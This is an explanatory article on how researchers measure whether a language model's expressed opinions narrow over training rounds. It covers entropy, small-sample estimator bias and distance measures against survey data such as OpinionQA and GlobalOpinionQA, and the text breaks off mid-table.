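# Measuring whether a language model's expressed values and opinions narrow over successive rounds of training

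## What does it mean for a model's expressed values to narrow?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment (a "token") that could come next. To write an answer, software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train the model in rounds, and each round can change which opinions it expresses on moral or political questions and how many different opinions it expresses. Researchers call a loss of range in these opinions "narrowing". For example, a model asked the same question about immigration a hundred times might give a fair mixture of answers before a round of training, but give one answer ninety-five times afterward.

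### From probabilities to a spread of answers

A model might be asked, "Should the country admit more immigrants, about as many as now, or fewer?", with the options labelled A, B and C. Right after the cue "Answer:", it might give a probability of 0.40 to A, 0.24 to B and 0.16 to C. The remaining 0.20 goes to tokens that don't answer the question. Dividing each letter's probability by the three letters' total, 0.80, gives 50% for "more", 30% for "about as many" and 20% for "fewer". These three shares are the model's answer distribution on this question.

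Models tend to favour certain letters or positions whatever the question, so real measurements need some correction. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, subtract each letter's average score over the whole test before rescaling. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, show the options in both orders and average the results.

When a model answers in free text instead of choosing a lettered option, researchers sample its answers. They can calculate the probability of any one answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but there are far too many possible answers to list. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, drew five answers to each question and used a second model, GPT-4o, to estimate whether each one supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

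### The rounds of training

Developers first produce a base model by training it only to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) suggests why such a model might mirror the people who wrote the text. If half of the writers who answer a question say "more", the training objective rewards the model for giving "more" a probability of about one half. The paper offers this as a hypothesis about internet users, who are not the same group as the public.

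Everything after that is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers supply example answers, and training makes the model more likely to give them. Dierking and colleagues point out that if every question comes with exactly one example answer, the ideal end point of SFT is a model that always gives that answer.

Next comes preference optimisation, which works from comparisons: given two answers, which is better? People make the comparisons, or a judge model does. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, describe the best-known version with a judge model, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which people write the principles and a model applies them. One method of preference optimisation, PPO, first fits a reward model that gives each answer a score and then trains the language model to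 score highly. Another, DPO, skips the reward model and fits the language model to the pairs directly. Both penalise the model for moving far from where it started, and the ideal result of both has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β gets larger as the penalty gets weaker. Because the reward is exponentiated, a small difference in reward can change the distribution a lot. If "about as many" earns a reward 0.1 higher than each of the other two answers and β is 20, its odds against each of them grow by a factor of e², about 7.4, and the distribution moves from 50/30/20 to 17/76/7. With β at 50, "about as many" gets more than 98%. In this way, a slight majority among the people who made the comparisons can become near-unanimity in the model's answers.

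Many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards the model when its output passes an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studies Olmo 3, a model family whose whole training sequence is public. In its "Think" line, the base model goes through SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, then DPO on about 200,000 pairs, then reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. This sequence is not fixed, since a parallel line, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

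In self-training, a model learns from text it generated itself. Sumit and colleagues had a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on those answers, and then had the resulting model answer the same questions again, for five cycles. Nobody corrected the answers or supplied better ones. Post-training uses examples or judgements from outside the model, so a fall in spread there may simply reflect one-sided data. In a closed loop like this one, a fall has to come from how the loop samples and fits the model's own output.

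For measurement, both count as training rounds. Each turns one version of the model into another, and a researcher can save the two versions as checkpoints and ask them the same questions.

### Expressed values, and why they imply no conviction

Bhatia and colleagues distinguish questions that call for a value judgement from questions that call for a fact. For example, "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" is value-laden, while "What is the current immigration rate?" is factual. They treat a model's values as hidden positions that show only through the stances in its answers. An expressed value is the stance a model takes when it answers a question that calls for a value judgement.

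There are good reasons to limit the claim to what a model expresses. Even with people, *STONIC* (2026) notes, value questionnaires infer priorities from answers rather than observing them, and recognising a value is not the same as preferring it. The inference is less secure with models. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models' stated preferences diverged substantially from the preferences their choices revealed, and in which a seemingly coherent set of values depended strongly on how researchers elicited the answers. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports two runs with the same models under the same conditions, in which changing only the wording changed the answers. Getting the same answer on every repetition shows that a test is reliable, but not that it measures values. So if the share of "more" answers falls from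 50% to 17% between two checkpoints, that is a finding about the model's output, and it doesn't require assuming that the model believed anything before or after.

### Narrowing, shift and sharpening

An answer distribution can become less spread out, change its favoured answer, or do both. The immigration question illustrates each case, starting from the same 50/30/20 split.

| | More | About as many | Fewer |
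|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Shift alone | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Narrowing together with a shift | 17% | 76% | 7% |
| Sharpening | 66% | 24% | 10% |

In a pure shift, the shares of "more" and "fewer" swap, so the model leans the other way but its answers are just as varied as before. Narrowing is any fall in the spread of answers, which researchers mostly measure by entropy. Entropy is highest when all answers are equally likely. The 17/76/7 row shows the result of the small reward gap above, where the spread falls and a different answer becomes the most likely.

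Sharpening narrows a model's answers without changing their ranking. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) defines it as any process that tilts a model towards the responses it is already most certain of. In the simplest version, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the model's own probability for it. Using this reward in the formula for preference optimisation, with β set to 1, squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If the model answers "more" to a question about immigration 50% of the time, and gives two other answers 30% and 20% of the time, the new probabilities are about 66%, 24% and 10%. Repeating the operation moves "more" towards 100%, even though the model has received no new argument or evidence about immigration.

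Huang and colleagues regard sharpening as useful. That is reasonable for mathematics, where a model's most likely answers are more often correct, but there is no similar reason to think its most likely answer about immigration is the right one. A survey that records only a model's top answer would miss sharpening, showing no change between the first and last rows of the table. Tests of knowledge can also miss it. Over five cycles of self-training, Sumit and colleagues found that accuracy moved only from 57.3% to 56.7% while the model grew steadily more confident.

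### Where spread can disappear

The table covers only one question, and a model can lose spread within individual questions while keeping plenty across them. For example, it might give the same answer every time to each of fifty policy questions, but take a left-wing position on half of them and a right-wing position on the rest.

People's answers to different questions are also correlated. For example, people who want more immigration tend to hold certain other views. A model could match the share of people who give each answer to every question and still lose these correlations. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) proposes a measure of this, self-correlation distance, because two common ways of comparing models with survey respondents treat each answer as independent of the others.

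Free-text answers can also differ in the concerns they raise. Ten essays that all support immigration may argue from ten different concerns, such as wages, family or asylum, or they may all argue from wages. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) criticises research on pluralism for looking at which way a model leans and neglecting the breadth of topics it raises. It also distinguishes repetition within one model from sameness between models. A study that follows one model through its training can detect only the repetition.

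Finally, a model's answers can stop varying across personas. A model told to answer as a retired farmer and then as a trade unionist should give different answers where such people differ. Dierking and colleagues call it steerability loss when explicit instructions to take another perspective stop working. They distinguish this from default collapse, in which the model's ordinary answers concentrate on one perspective, and neither implies the other.

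### Three kinds of pluralism

Judging that a model has become too narrow requires some idea of what breadth would look like. Sorensen and colleagues offer three, and most later work uses their terms.

A model is distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as some chosen population does. In Ziems and colleagues' example, if 70% of the population holds an opinion, the model expresses it 70% of the time. Anyone who uses a model to simulate survey respondents needs this property. Choosing the population is difficult, though, since a general-purpose chatbot has no natural one. Strict proportionality would also reproduce harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

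A model is Overton-pluralistic if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers in one reply. The term comes from the "Overton window" of politically acceptable ideas. Asked about immigration, such a model would give the case for increasing it, for keeping it about the same and for reducing it. Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and too wide a range produces false balance.

Steerable pluralism means that a model answers faithfully from a perspective the user requests, such as that of a Catholic bishop or a libertarian economist. The approach risks stereotyping, and it requires deciding which perspectives to rule out.

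These ideals can conflict, which affects how to interpret a measurement. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) put 434 short controversial questions to the base and chat versions of Llama 2, five times each. The base model mostly said yes or no. The chat model gave both sides far more often, and its five answers to each question were more alike. Entropy over stances fell, so the model had narrowed by the distributional standard, but it had improved by the Overton standard because more of its answers covered both sides.

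### Is narrowing a fault?

One argument for preserving a model's range of expressed values is that many different people use it. Sorensen and colleagues argue that training towards an average preference treats human disagreement as noise when it is information, that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, and that many societies value the acceptance of competing views for its own sake. When they compared models with survey data, almost every base model was closer to the human answers than its post-trained counterpart. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) stresses that the perspectives lost are those already rare in the training data. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) adds that narrow output may narrow the user's own range of ideas. Testing this last claim requires evidence about people, not only measurements of a model.

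However, post-training is meant to narrow what a model says. A base model asked for advice may produce insults, a confused ramble or a stray block of computer code, and losing that kind of variety does no harm. Lake and colleagues think this explains much of the reported decline in variety. The content they found in base-model answers but not in the chat model's tended to come from unhelpful answers. Sorensen and colleagues themselves accept that random variation is unwelcome where an operator needs tight control, as in customer support.

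Some of the lost variety may come from the model giving fewer wrong answers, and researchers can measure how much when answers are checkable. Karouzos and colleagues compared the variety among all sampled answers with the variety among correct ones only. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the drop in variety remained when they looked only at correct answers, against 38% on a set of programming problems. So even where correctness is easy to define, the share of the loss that comes from removing wrong answers differs widely between tasks. Questions about immigration policy have no answer key, so a researcher who calls a vanished answer "low quality" is judging that it was not a reasonable view, and has to defend that judgment separately.

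How much narrowing matters also depends on whether the model can still express the lost views on request. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with meat by default, which does little harm if it switches as soon as the user turns out to be vegan. But their experiments suggest that models can fail to switch. They trained three models towards one side of various cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. As training went on, the models became worse at taking the opposite side on instruction, and even at recognising which answer belonged to it. This is hard to explain as the removal of bad answers, since both sides of each question were reasonable. However, the training was deliberately one-sided, unlike commercial post-training. The damage was also partly reversible. In Llama-3.1, a small amount of further training on recognition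 questions alone raised both abilities from near zero to over 90%, and the model's default answers changed little.

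## How is entropy over survey answers calculated, and what does a fall in it show?

Entropy measures how evenly a model's probability is spread over the possible answers to a question. To calculate it, a researcher first needs the probability of each answer, and how they get those probabilities depends on what the model's developer makes available.

If the token probabilities are visible, one prompt per question is enough. For *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's yearly American Community Survey. They read and rescaled the probabilities of the option letters, as in the immigration example. OpenAI showed them the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, so they had to estimate the rest for its models.

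If the probabilities are hidden, the researcher asks the same question many times and counts the answers. Counting is also safer for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports almost zero entropy in option probabilities read after the reasoning, with 0.054 bits for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.001 bits for DeepSeek-V3.1. The reasoning often contained a sentence like "the correct answer is 3", so the models were partly copying an answer they had already given. A fresh run of the reasoning might produce a different answer, which only repeated sampling would reveal.

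Both checkpoints also need the same prompt format. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured next-token entropy in five post-trained models and found it significantly lower in the assistant's turns than in the user's. If a researcher gives the base model plain text and the post-trained model a chat format, some of the fall in entropy may come from the format.

For expressed values, the relevant figure is the entropy over answers rather than over tokens, because a model can phrase one opinion in many ways. Token entropy and answer entropy need not move together. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that DPO cut token entropy by 34% in one model family, and cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning raised token entropy while it lowered answer entropy.

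### The formulas and a worked example

For k options with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

An option with zero probability adds nothing to the sum. Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Papers use both, so readers may need to convert figures before comparing them.

Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log k, when all k options are equally likely. Two-option questions therefore can't score above 1 bit, while four-option questions can reach 2. Normalised entropy removes this difference:

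normalised entropy = H / log k

Suppose a researcher asks a model how strongly it agrees that the country should admit more immigrants, before further training (round 0) and after three rounds.

| | Round 0 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 25% | 5% |
| Agree | 25% | 70% |
| Disagree | 25% | 20% |
| Strongly disagree | 25% | 5% |
| Entropy | 2 bits | 1.26 bits |
| Normalised entropy | 1 | 0.63 |
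| Effective number of answers (exponential of entropy) | 4 | 2.39 |
| Effective number of answers (inverse Simpson) | 4 | 1.87 |

At round 3 the four options contribute 0.22, 0.36, 0.46 and 0.22 bits, which add up to 1.26.

A fall of 0.74 bits is hard to picture, which is why the table also gives effective numbers of answers. These express the spread as the number of equally common answers that would produce it. One version is exp(H), with H in nats, or equivalently 2 to the power of H in bits. The other is the inverse Simpson index:

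inverse Simpson = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

The sum of squared probabilities is the chance that two independent answers from the model agree. It rises from 25% at round 0 to 53.5% at round 3, so its inverse falls from 4 to 1.87. Political scientists use this inverse to count the effective number of parties in a parliament.

The exponential of entropy gives more weight to rare answers than the inverse Simpson number does. Suppose a fourth round removes both "strongly" options and leaves 75% "agree" and 25% "disagree". The exponential of entropy falls by 27%, from 2.39 to 1.75, but the inverse Simpson number falls by only 14%, from 1.87 to 1.60. The entropy version is therefore better for studying the loss of minority views, while the inverse Simpson number is better for asking how often two users would get the same answer.

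### One question at a time, or all of them together

Two methods give a single entropy figure for a survey with many questions, and their results can be very different. One calculates the entropy of the answers to each question and takes the mean. The other pools the answers to all the questions into one distribution and calculates its entropy.

Take again the model with fixed left-wing positions on half of its policy questions and fixed right-wing positions on the rest. With two options per question, its mean entropy is 0 bits and its pooled entropy is 1 bit. If each question has equal weight, the two are related exactly:

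pooled entropy = mean entropy per question + mutual information between question and answer

Mutual information here measures how much the answer distribution changes from question to question. It is never negative, so the entropy of the pooled answers is never below the mean entropy of the answers to each question.

The mean measures how much the model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. If a model goes from 50/50 on every question to the fixed pattern just described, the mean falls from 1 bit to 0 while the pooled figure stays at 1 bit. The pooled figure measures how evenly the model's answers to all the questions, taken together, are split between left and right. Suppose a model starts at 90% left-wing on half of the questions and 90% right-wing on the others, and training makes it 90% left-wing on all of them. The mean stays at 0.47 bits, while the pooled figure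 falls from 1 bit to 0.47. A study that reports only one of these figures will miss one of these changes.

Pooling answers across questions makes sense only if the options mean the same thing in every question. Pooling the letters A to D across unrelated questions mostly measures the model's bias toward particular letters.

### An early use: the 2023 survey of moral beliefs

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, applied entropy to moral questions. The models are long out of date, but the design is still useful. They wrote 680 ambiguous scenarios, in which neither of two actions was clearly better (such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life), and 687 clear ones, in which one action plainly was (such as braking for a pedestrian). They gave each scenario to 28 models in six forms (three wordings, each with the two actions in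 both orders), and drew ten answers per form for the ambiguous scenarios and five for the clear ones.

They then calculated both the entropy of the answers pooled over the six forms and the mean of the six separate entropies. This is the same distinction as before, with forms of one question in place of different questions. A model that always picks the first action under three forms and the second under the other three has a pooled entropy of 1 bit and a mean of 0. The pooled figure makes the model look undecided, but its answer depends on the form of the question.

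Most models were uncertain about the ambiguous scenarios, as one would hope. A group of mostly large commercial models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, had an average pooled entropy of about 0.7 bits, roughly the entropy of an 80/20 split. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's text-bison-001 also tended to prefer the same actions. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences had produced these leanings. This is plausible, but the survey couldn't test it because all 28 models had already been fine-tuned, and it compared different companies' products rather than checkpoints of one model.

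When a model gave no valid answer under some form, they entered a 50/50 split, which has the highest possible entropy. This would cause trouble in a tracking study because it treats complete refusal as complete uncertainty.

### Small samples make entropy look too low

Putting the observed shares of answers straight into the entropy formula gives the plug-in estimate. With only five or ten answers per question, this estimate is too low on average, because rare options often don't appear and chance unevenness in the counts looks like a real preference. With one answer, it is always zero, however varied the model's answers would be over many samples.

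Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, give the proof. Entropy is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality the average entropy of noisy estimates is never above the entropy of the true distribution. To a first approximation, for N samples:

bias ≈ −(k − 1) / (2N) nats

With four options and five samples, this is 0.3 nats (0.43 bits), more than half of the fall in the worked example.

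Using the same questions and the same number of samples in both rounds cancels only part of the bias. Averaging over every possible set of five answers gives an expected plug-in entropy of 1.46 bits at round 0, where the true value is 2, and 0.85 bits at round 3, where the true value is 1.26. The measured fall is 0.61 bits and the true fall is 0.74, so the plug-in estimate understates the narrowing in this example. The bias is smaller at round 3 because it shrinks as a model approaches a single answer, and it is zero for a model that always gives the same answer.

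Unequal sample sizes are more dangerous. Suppose a model's views stay evenly spread over four options, but it starts to refuse, so that the number of valid answers per question falls from 20 to 5. The expected entropy estimate drops from 1.89 bits to 1.46, and a researcher would wrongly report that the model's views had narrowed.

Errors of this type have inflated published results in linguistics. One study measured the link between the grammatical gender of nouns and the adjectives used with them as a difference between two entropies. When Arora and colleagues repeated the study with a better estimator, the effect shrank in all seven languages (from 20.5% to 10.5% in Spanish), although it remained statistically significant in five.

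The simplest correction, Miller–Madow, adds the missing amount back:

corrected entropy = plug-in entropy + (k − 1) / (2N) nats

There are two versions of it in use. Arora and colleagues define k as the number of possible options. In *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008), it is the number of options that actually appeared in the sample. For a tracking study the choice matters:

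| Five samples per question | Round 0 | Round 3 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True entropy | 2.00 | 1.26 | 0.74 |
| Plug-in estimate (expected) | 1.46 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Corrected, k = all four options | 1.90 | 1.28 | 0.61 |
| Corrected, k = options that appeared | 1.76 | 1.01 | 0.75 |

Basing the correction on all the options gets each round's entropy nearly right, but it adds the same constant to both rounds, so it can't fix the error in the fall between them. Basing it only on the options that appeared leaves both rounds about 0.24 bits too low, which makes the fall almost exactly right. That match is partly luck, and it won't be as close for other distributions.

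Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, faced the same problem when estimating entropy from five sampled answers at each step of a mathematical argument. Zhao tested whether entropy ever rose between steps. The smallest rise among the arguments classed as irregular was 0.12 nats, and one more or one fewer distinct answer changes the correction by only 0.1 nats, so Zhao could conclude that the correction would not overturn the results. Anyone reporting a small fall between checkpoints could likewise compare it with the change in the correction.

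A more elaborate correction, Chao–Shen, uses the number of answers that appeared exactly once to estimate how much of the distribution the sample missed. It suits open-ended questions, where the number of possible answers is unknown. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) grouped free-text answers by meaning and compared entropy estimates from 10 samples with a reference value from 100. Chao–Shen had a smaller average error than the plug-in estimate for every model and dataset they tried.

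The Chao–Shen estimator is a poor fit for a four-point scale, though, because its formula cannot account for the list of options being complete. If two of five answers fall on one option and one falls on each of the others, it gives 3.29 bits, when the maximum for four options is 2.

The better remedy for a closed question is to draw more samples. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) proves that the plug-in estimate is reliable only when samples far outnumber options. That is easy to arrange with four options, where a hundred answers per question reduce the bias to about 0.02 bits. Reading the option probabilities directly avoids this bias.

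### What a fall in entropy leaves open

Even a perfectly estimated fall in entropy does not show which answer became more common. If the 70% for "agree" and the 5% for "strongly disagree" in the round 3 column were swapped, every measure in the table would stay the same. *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average "ethical entropy" of 0.70 nats for less-aligned models from four families and 0.12 nats for their instruction-tuned counterparts. As effective numbers, that is a fall from about 2.0 to about 1.1. The paper treats the low figure as the product of successful alignment work, but this claim needs separate evidence about what the models said, because a model that consistently gave the worst available answer would also have low entropy.

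Entropy also doesn't depend on the order of the answer options. A model split evenly between "agree" and "disagree" scores 1 bit, as does one split evenly between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree", although the second is far more polarised.

High entropy is harder to interpret than low entropy. The flat distribution at round 0 might come from a model that reflects a real division of opinion, or from one that can't make sense of the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found strong signs that base models can't make sense of the questions. In the US census, answers about sex are split almost evenly, while nearly everyone answers no to having given birth in the past year. The base models' entropy was about the same for both questions. After the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, to remove biases such as favouring A, normalised entropy was close to 1 for base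 models of every size on every question. Instruction-tuned models' entropy varied more from question to question, though it generally stayed above that of the census.

This affects how to read the usual comparison between a base model and its post-trained version. Sorensen and colleagues found that entropy fell after post-training in the models they compared, and asked for more research into its role. Some of that fall may be a loss in the range of views, and some may come from the model starting to respond to the content of the question, which shouldn't be counted as a loss.

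Training can also raise entropy without making a model more pluralistic. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, fine-tuning raised the entropy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct in every language tested, while the probability the model gave to the correct answer hardly changed.

Researchers can use the clear-cut scenarios in the survey by Scherrer and colleagues to tell the two explanations apart. A model that understands the format should put most of its probability on braking for the pedestrian, even if it splits its probability on assisted suicide. Several of the smallest models in that survey were also uncertain about the clear cases, so their uncertainty about the hard ones was weak evidence about their opinions. If the round 0 model in the worked example also gave 25% to each option on questions with an obvious answer, the fall in its entropy to 1.26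 bits would not be evidence that it had lost any opinions.

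## How is a model's distance from human opinion measured?

Entropy describes a model's answers in isolation. If a model answers "agree" 70% of the time, whether that is too narrow depends partly on how people answer. Many researchers therefore compare the model's answer distribution with that of a reference population, usually the respondents to an opinion survey. The result can depend on which population they choose and which formula they use to measure the distance between the two distributions.

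### OpinionQA and the Wasserstein distance

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, the best-known dataset for this comparison. OpinionQA has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls of Americans, on subjects such as guns, privacy and family life, each with the answers of thousands of people. Pew also recorded the respondents' age, religion, income, party and other traits, so the researchers could compare models with 60 demographic groups as well as with the whole public. They gave each model one question at a time and read its answer distribution from the probabilities of the option letters. They left the option "Refused" out of this distribution and compared refusals separately.

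To compare the two distributions they used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by one step on the scale costs 0.10, and moving them by two steps costs 0.20. For k options in order, the calculation is short:

W = Σ |F(j) − G(j)|, for j from 1 to k − 1

Here F(j) is the share of people who chose option j or an earlier one, and G(j) is the same share for the model.

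Wasserstein distance was chosen because it accounts for the order that most survey options have. Suppose everyone in a survey says that easy access to guns contributes "a great deal" to gun violence. A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one option away, so its distance is 1, while a model that always answers "not at all" is at the opposite end of the scale, three options away, so its distance is 3. Many other measures give both models the same score because neither ever chose the answer that people chose.

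Some options don't fit on the scale. If the last one was a hedge such as "neither good nor bad", Santurkar and colleagues placed it at the midpoint of the others. They then divided each distance by its maximum, k − 1, and averaged over the questions:

representativeness = average of [1 − W / (k − 1)]

A score of 1 means a perfect match on every question. No model can reach 1 for every group at once, because some groups disagree with each other, as Democrats and Republicans do about guns.

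### What the 2023 study found

The nine models, from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, belong to the GPT-3 generation, so their scores are out of date. None of them represented the American public well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was, and most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. All the models poorly matched the opinions of people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers.

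Models tuned with human feedback were generally less representative of human opinion than base models. Base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views, while OpenAI's tuned models were closest to liberal, well-educated and well-paid people. AI21's tuned model stayed close to its base models in this respect. Tuning also narrowed the range of answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option, and its answers implied over 99% approval of Joe Biden.

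Santurkar and colleagues tested whether models reflected the disagreement within a political group or only its most common answer. They sharpened each group's answers until nearly all the weight fell on the most common one, then compared the models with both the real and the sharpened versions. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 matched the sharpened opinions of liberals and moderates. Judged only by its top answers, the model would have seemed highly representative of Democrats, although it had lost the disagreement among them.

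However, these were commercial products, and "human feedback" covered different kinds of training. OpenAI made two of the three tuned models by supervised fine-tuning. The study therefore shows a difference between base and tuned models of that period, but not which training round caused it.

### GlobalOpinionQA and the Jensen–Shannon distance

A second dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, covers many countries and contains 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) put these questions to one Anthropic model and compared its answers with those from each country.

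For this they used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which builds on another measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the human distribution and Q is the model's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

KL is zero when the two are identical and grows when the model gives little probability to answers that many people choose. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

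JS divergence = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common. Readers should check which of the two measures a paper reports, because a divergence of 0.04 corresponds to a distance of 0.20.

The model's answers were most similar to those of the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions, its answers were also much less varied than those of any public. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. Telling the model to answer as someone from Russia brought its overall scores closer to Russia's, but sometimes replaced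 one extreme with another. On sex between unmarried adults, the probability of "morally unacceptable" rose from 0.8% to 73.9%, while about 31% of Russians give that answer.

Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of training on human feedback and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled most. The model's opinions could still have narrowed, because its answers can move away from every country's by a similar amount without changing how the countries rank by similarity to the model.

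### When each measure misleads

Neither KL nor Jensen–Shannon accounts for the order of the options. In the example about guns, the Jensen–Shannon distance is 1 both for the model that always picks "a fair amount" and for the one that always picks "not at all". If a training round moved a model from "not at all" to "a fair amount", the model would be much closer to the public, but the distance would still be 1.

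The Wasserstein distance requires the answer options to be in order, even when they have no natural order. The options in the question about unmarried adults were "morally acceptable", "morally unacceptable", "not a moral issue" and "depends on the situation". Numbering them from 1 to 4 would put "acceptable" closer to "unacceptable" than to "depends on the situation", which makes no sense. Jensen–Shannon, which ignores order, is the better choice for such questions. Even when the options are ordered, the Wasserstein distance as OpinionQA uses it assumes equal steps between them, so going from "agree" to "disagree" counts as the same distance as going from "strongly agree" to "agree".

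KL is infinite when the model gives zero probability to an answer that some people choose. Zeros are common when researchers estimate probabilities by counting sampled answers. An answer with a true probability of 1% has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 samples. Replacing zeros with a small number makes the divergence finite, but its size then depends on the number chosen. If 20% of people choose an answer and the model never does, that answer adds about 1.5 bits when the replacement is 0.001 and about 3.5 bits when it is 0.000001. Swapping P and Q avoids the infinity as long as every answer has some human support, but an answer that the model has dropped then adds nothing to the sum, which makes the swapped version poorly suited to studying lost opinions.

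### The same narrowing can move a model either way

In the worked example for entropy, a model's answers go from an even split at round 0 to 5%, 70%, 20% and 5% at round 3, in order from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". If the public is divided, with 10%, 40%, 30% and 20% choosing these options, the Wasserstein distance rises. Summing the absolute differences between the model's and the public's cumulative shares gives 0.15 + 0 + 0.05 = 0.20 at round 0 and 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.45 at round 3. If the public instead nearly agrees, with 5%, 75%, 15% and 5%, the distance falls from 0.70 to 0.05.

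| | Round 0 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Divided public** | | |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| KL divergence, public to model | 0.15 bits | 0.35 bits |
| **Near-consensus** | | |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| KL divergence, public to model | 0.85 bits | 0.01 bits |

All three measures agree, so the choice of formula doesn't explain the difference. The model's entropy fell by 0.74 bits in both cases, and whether this brought it closer to people depends on how people's own answers are distributed. An average over a whole survey therefore depends on how many of its questions divide the public. A model that narrows on every question could move closer to the public on a survey of mostly near-consensus questions and further away on a survey of mostly controversial ones.

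The example also shows that random answers can score well. Against the divided public, the flat distribution at round 0 has a representativeness of 0.93, while a model that always says "agree" scores 0.73. It therefore helps to report the score of a uniform distribution alongside the model's, as *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) does when comparing base and post-trained models. Otherwise, a base model that doesn't understand the questions may appear to represent a divided public well. This also fits Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' finding that models seem closest to whichever groups give nearly uniform answers.

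*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares only the spread of answers. It uses a collision ratio, which is the chance that two answers from the model match divided by the chance that two respondents agree. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the population. In the example, two people from the divided public agree 30% of the time, while two answers from the model match 25% of the time at round 0 and 53.5% at round 3. The ratio rises from 0.83 to 1.78, so the model goes from slightly too varied to much too uniform. Like entropy, the ratio doesn't show which answer became more common.

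### Models before and after alignment

Sorensen and colleagues' comparison of base and post-trained models is the clearest early test of whether post-training moves models away from human opinion. They used a 120-item personality questionnaire and 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that both Americans and Japanese people had answered. Base models don't reliably answer with a letter, so the researchers put a few example questions with randomly chosen answers before each question, and averaged the results over five such prompts.

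The post-trained model was further from the American, Japanese and German publics in every pair. The study's only exception was GPT-3 on the personality questionnaire, and it isn't certain that the "before" model in that pair is the ancestor of the "after" one. No model came as close to the American or Japanese public as those two publics are to each other (0.26).

The entropies help explain this. Americans' answers had an average entropy of 0.99. The base models were 20% to 41% above that level, and all but one of the post-trained models were 18% to 48% below it. So the models' answers were more varied than people's before post-training and mostly less varied afterward.

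Sorensen and colleagues then checked how much of the similarity came from entropy alone. They randomly shuffled the labels on each model's distribution, so that a model with 70% on "agree" might now have 70% on "strongly disagree". Shuffling keeps the entropy exactly the same but destroys any match between the model's favoured answers and people's. These are the Jensen–Shannon distances from the American public:

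| Base model and its post-trained version | Base | Post-trained | Base, shuffled | Post-trained, shuffled |
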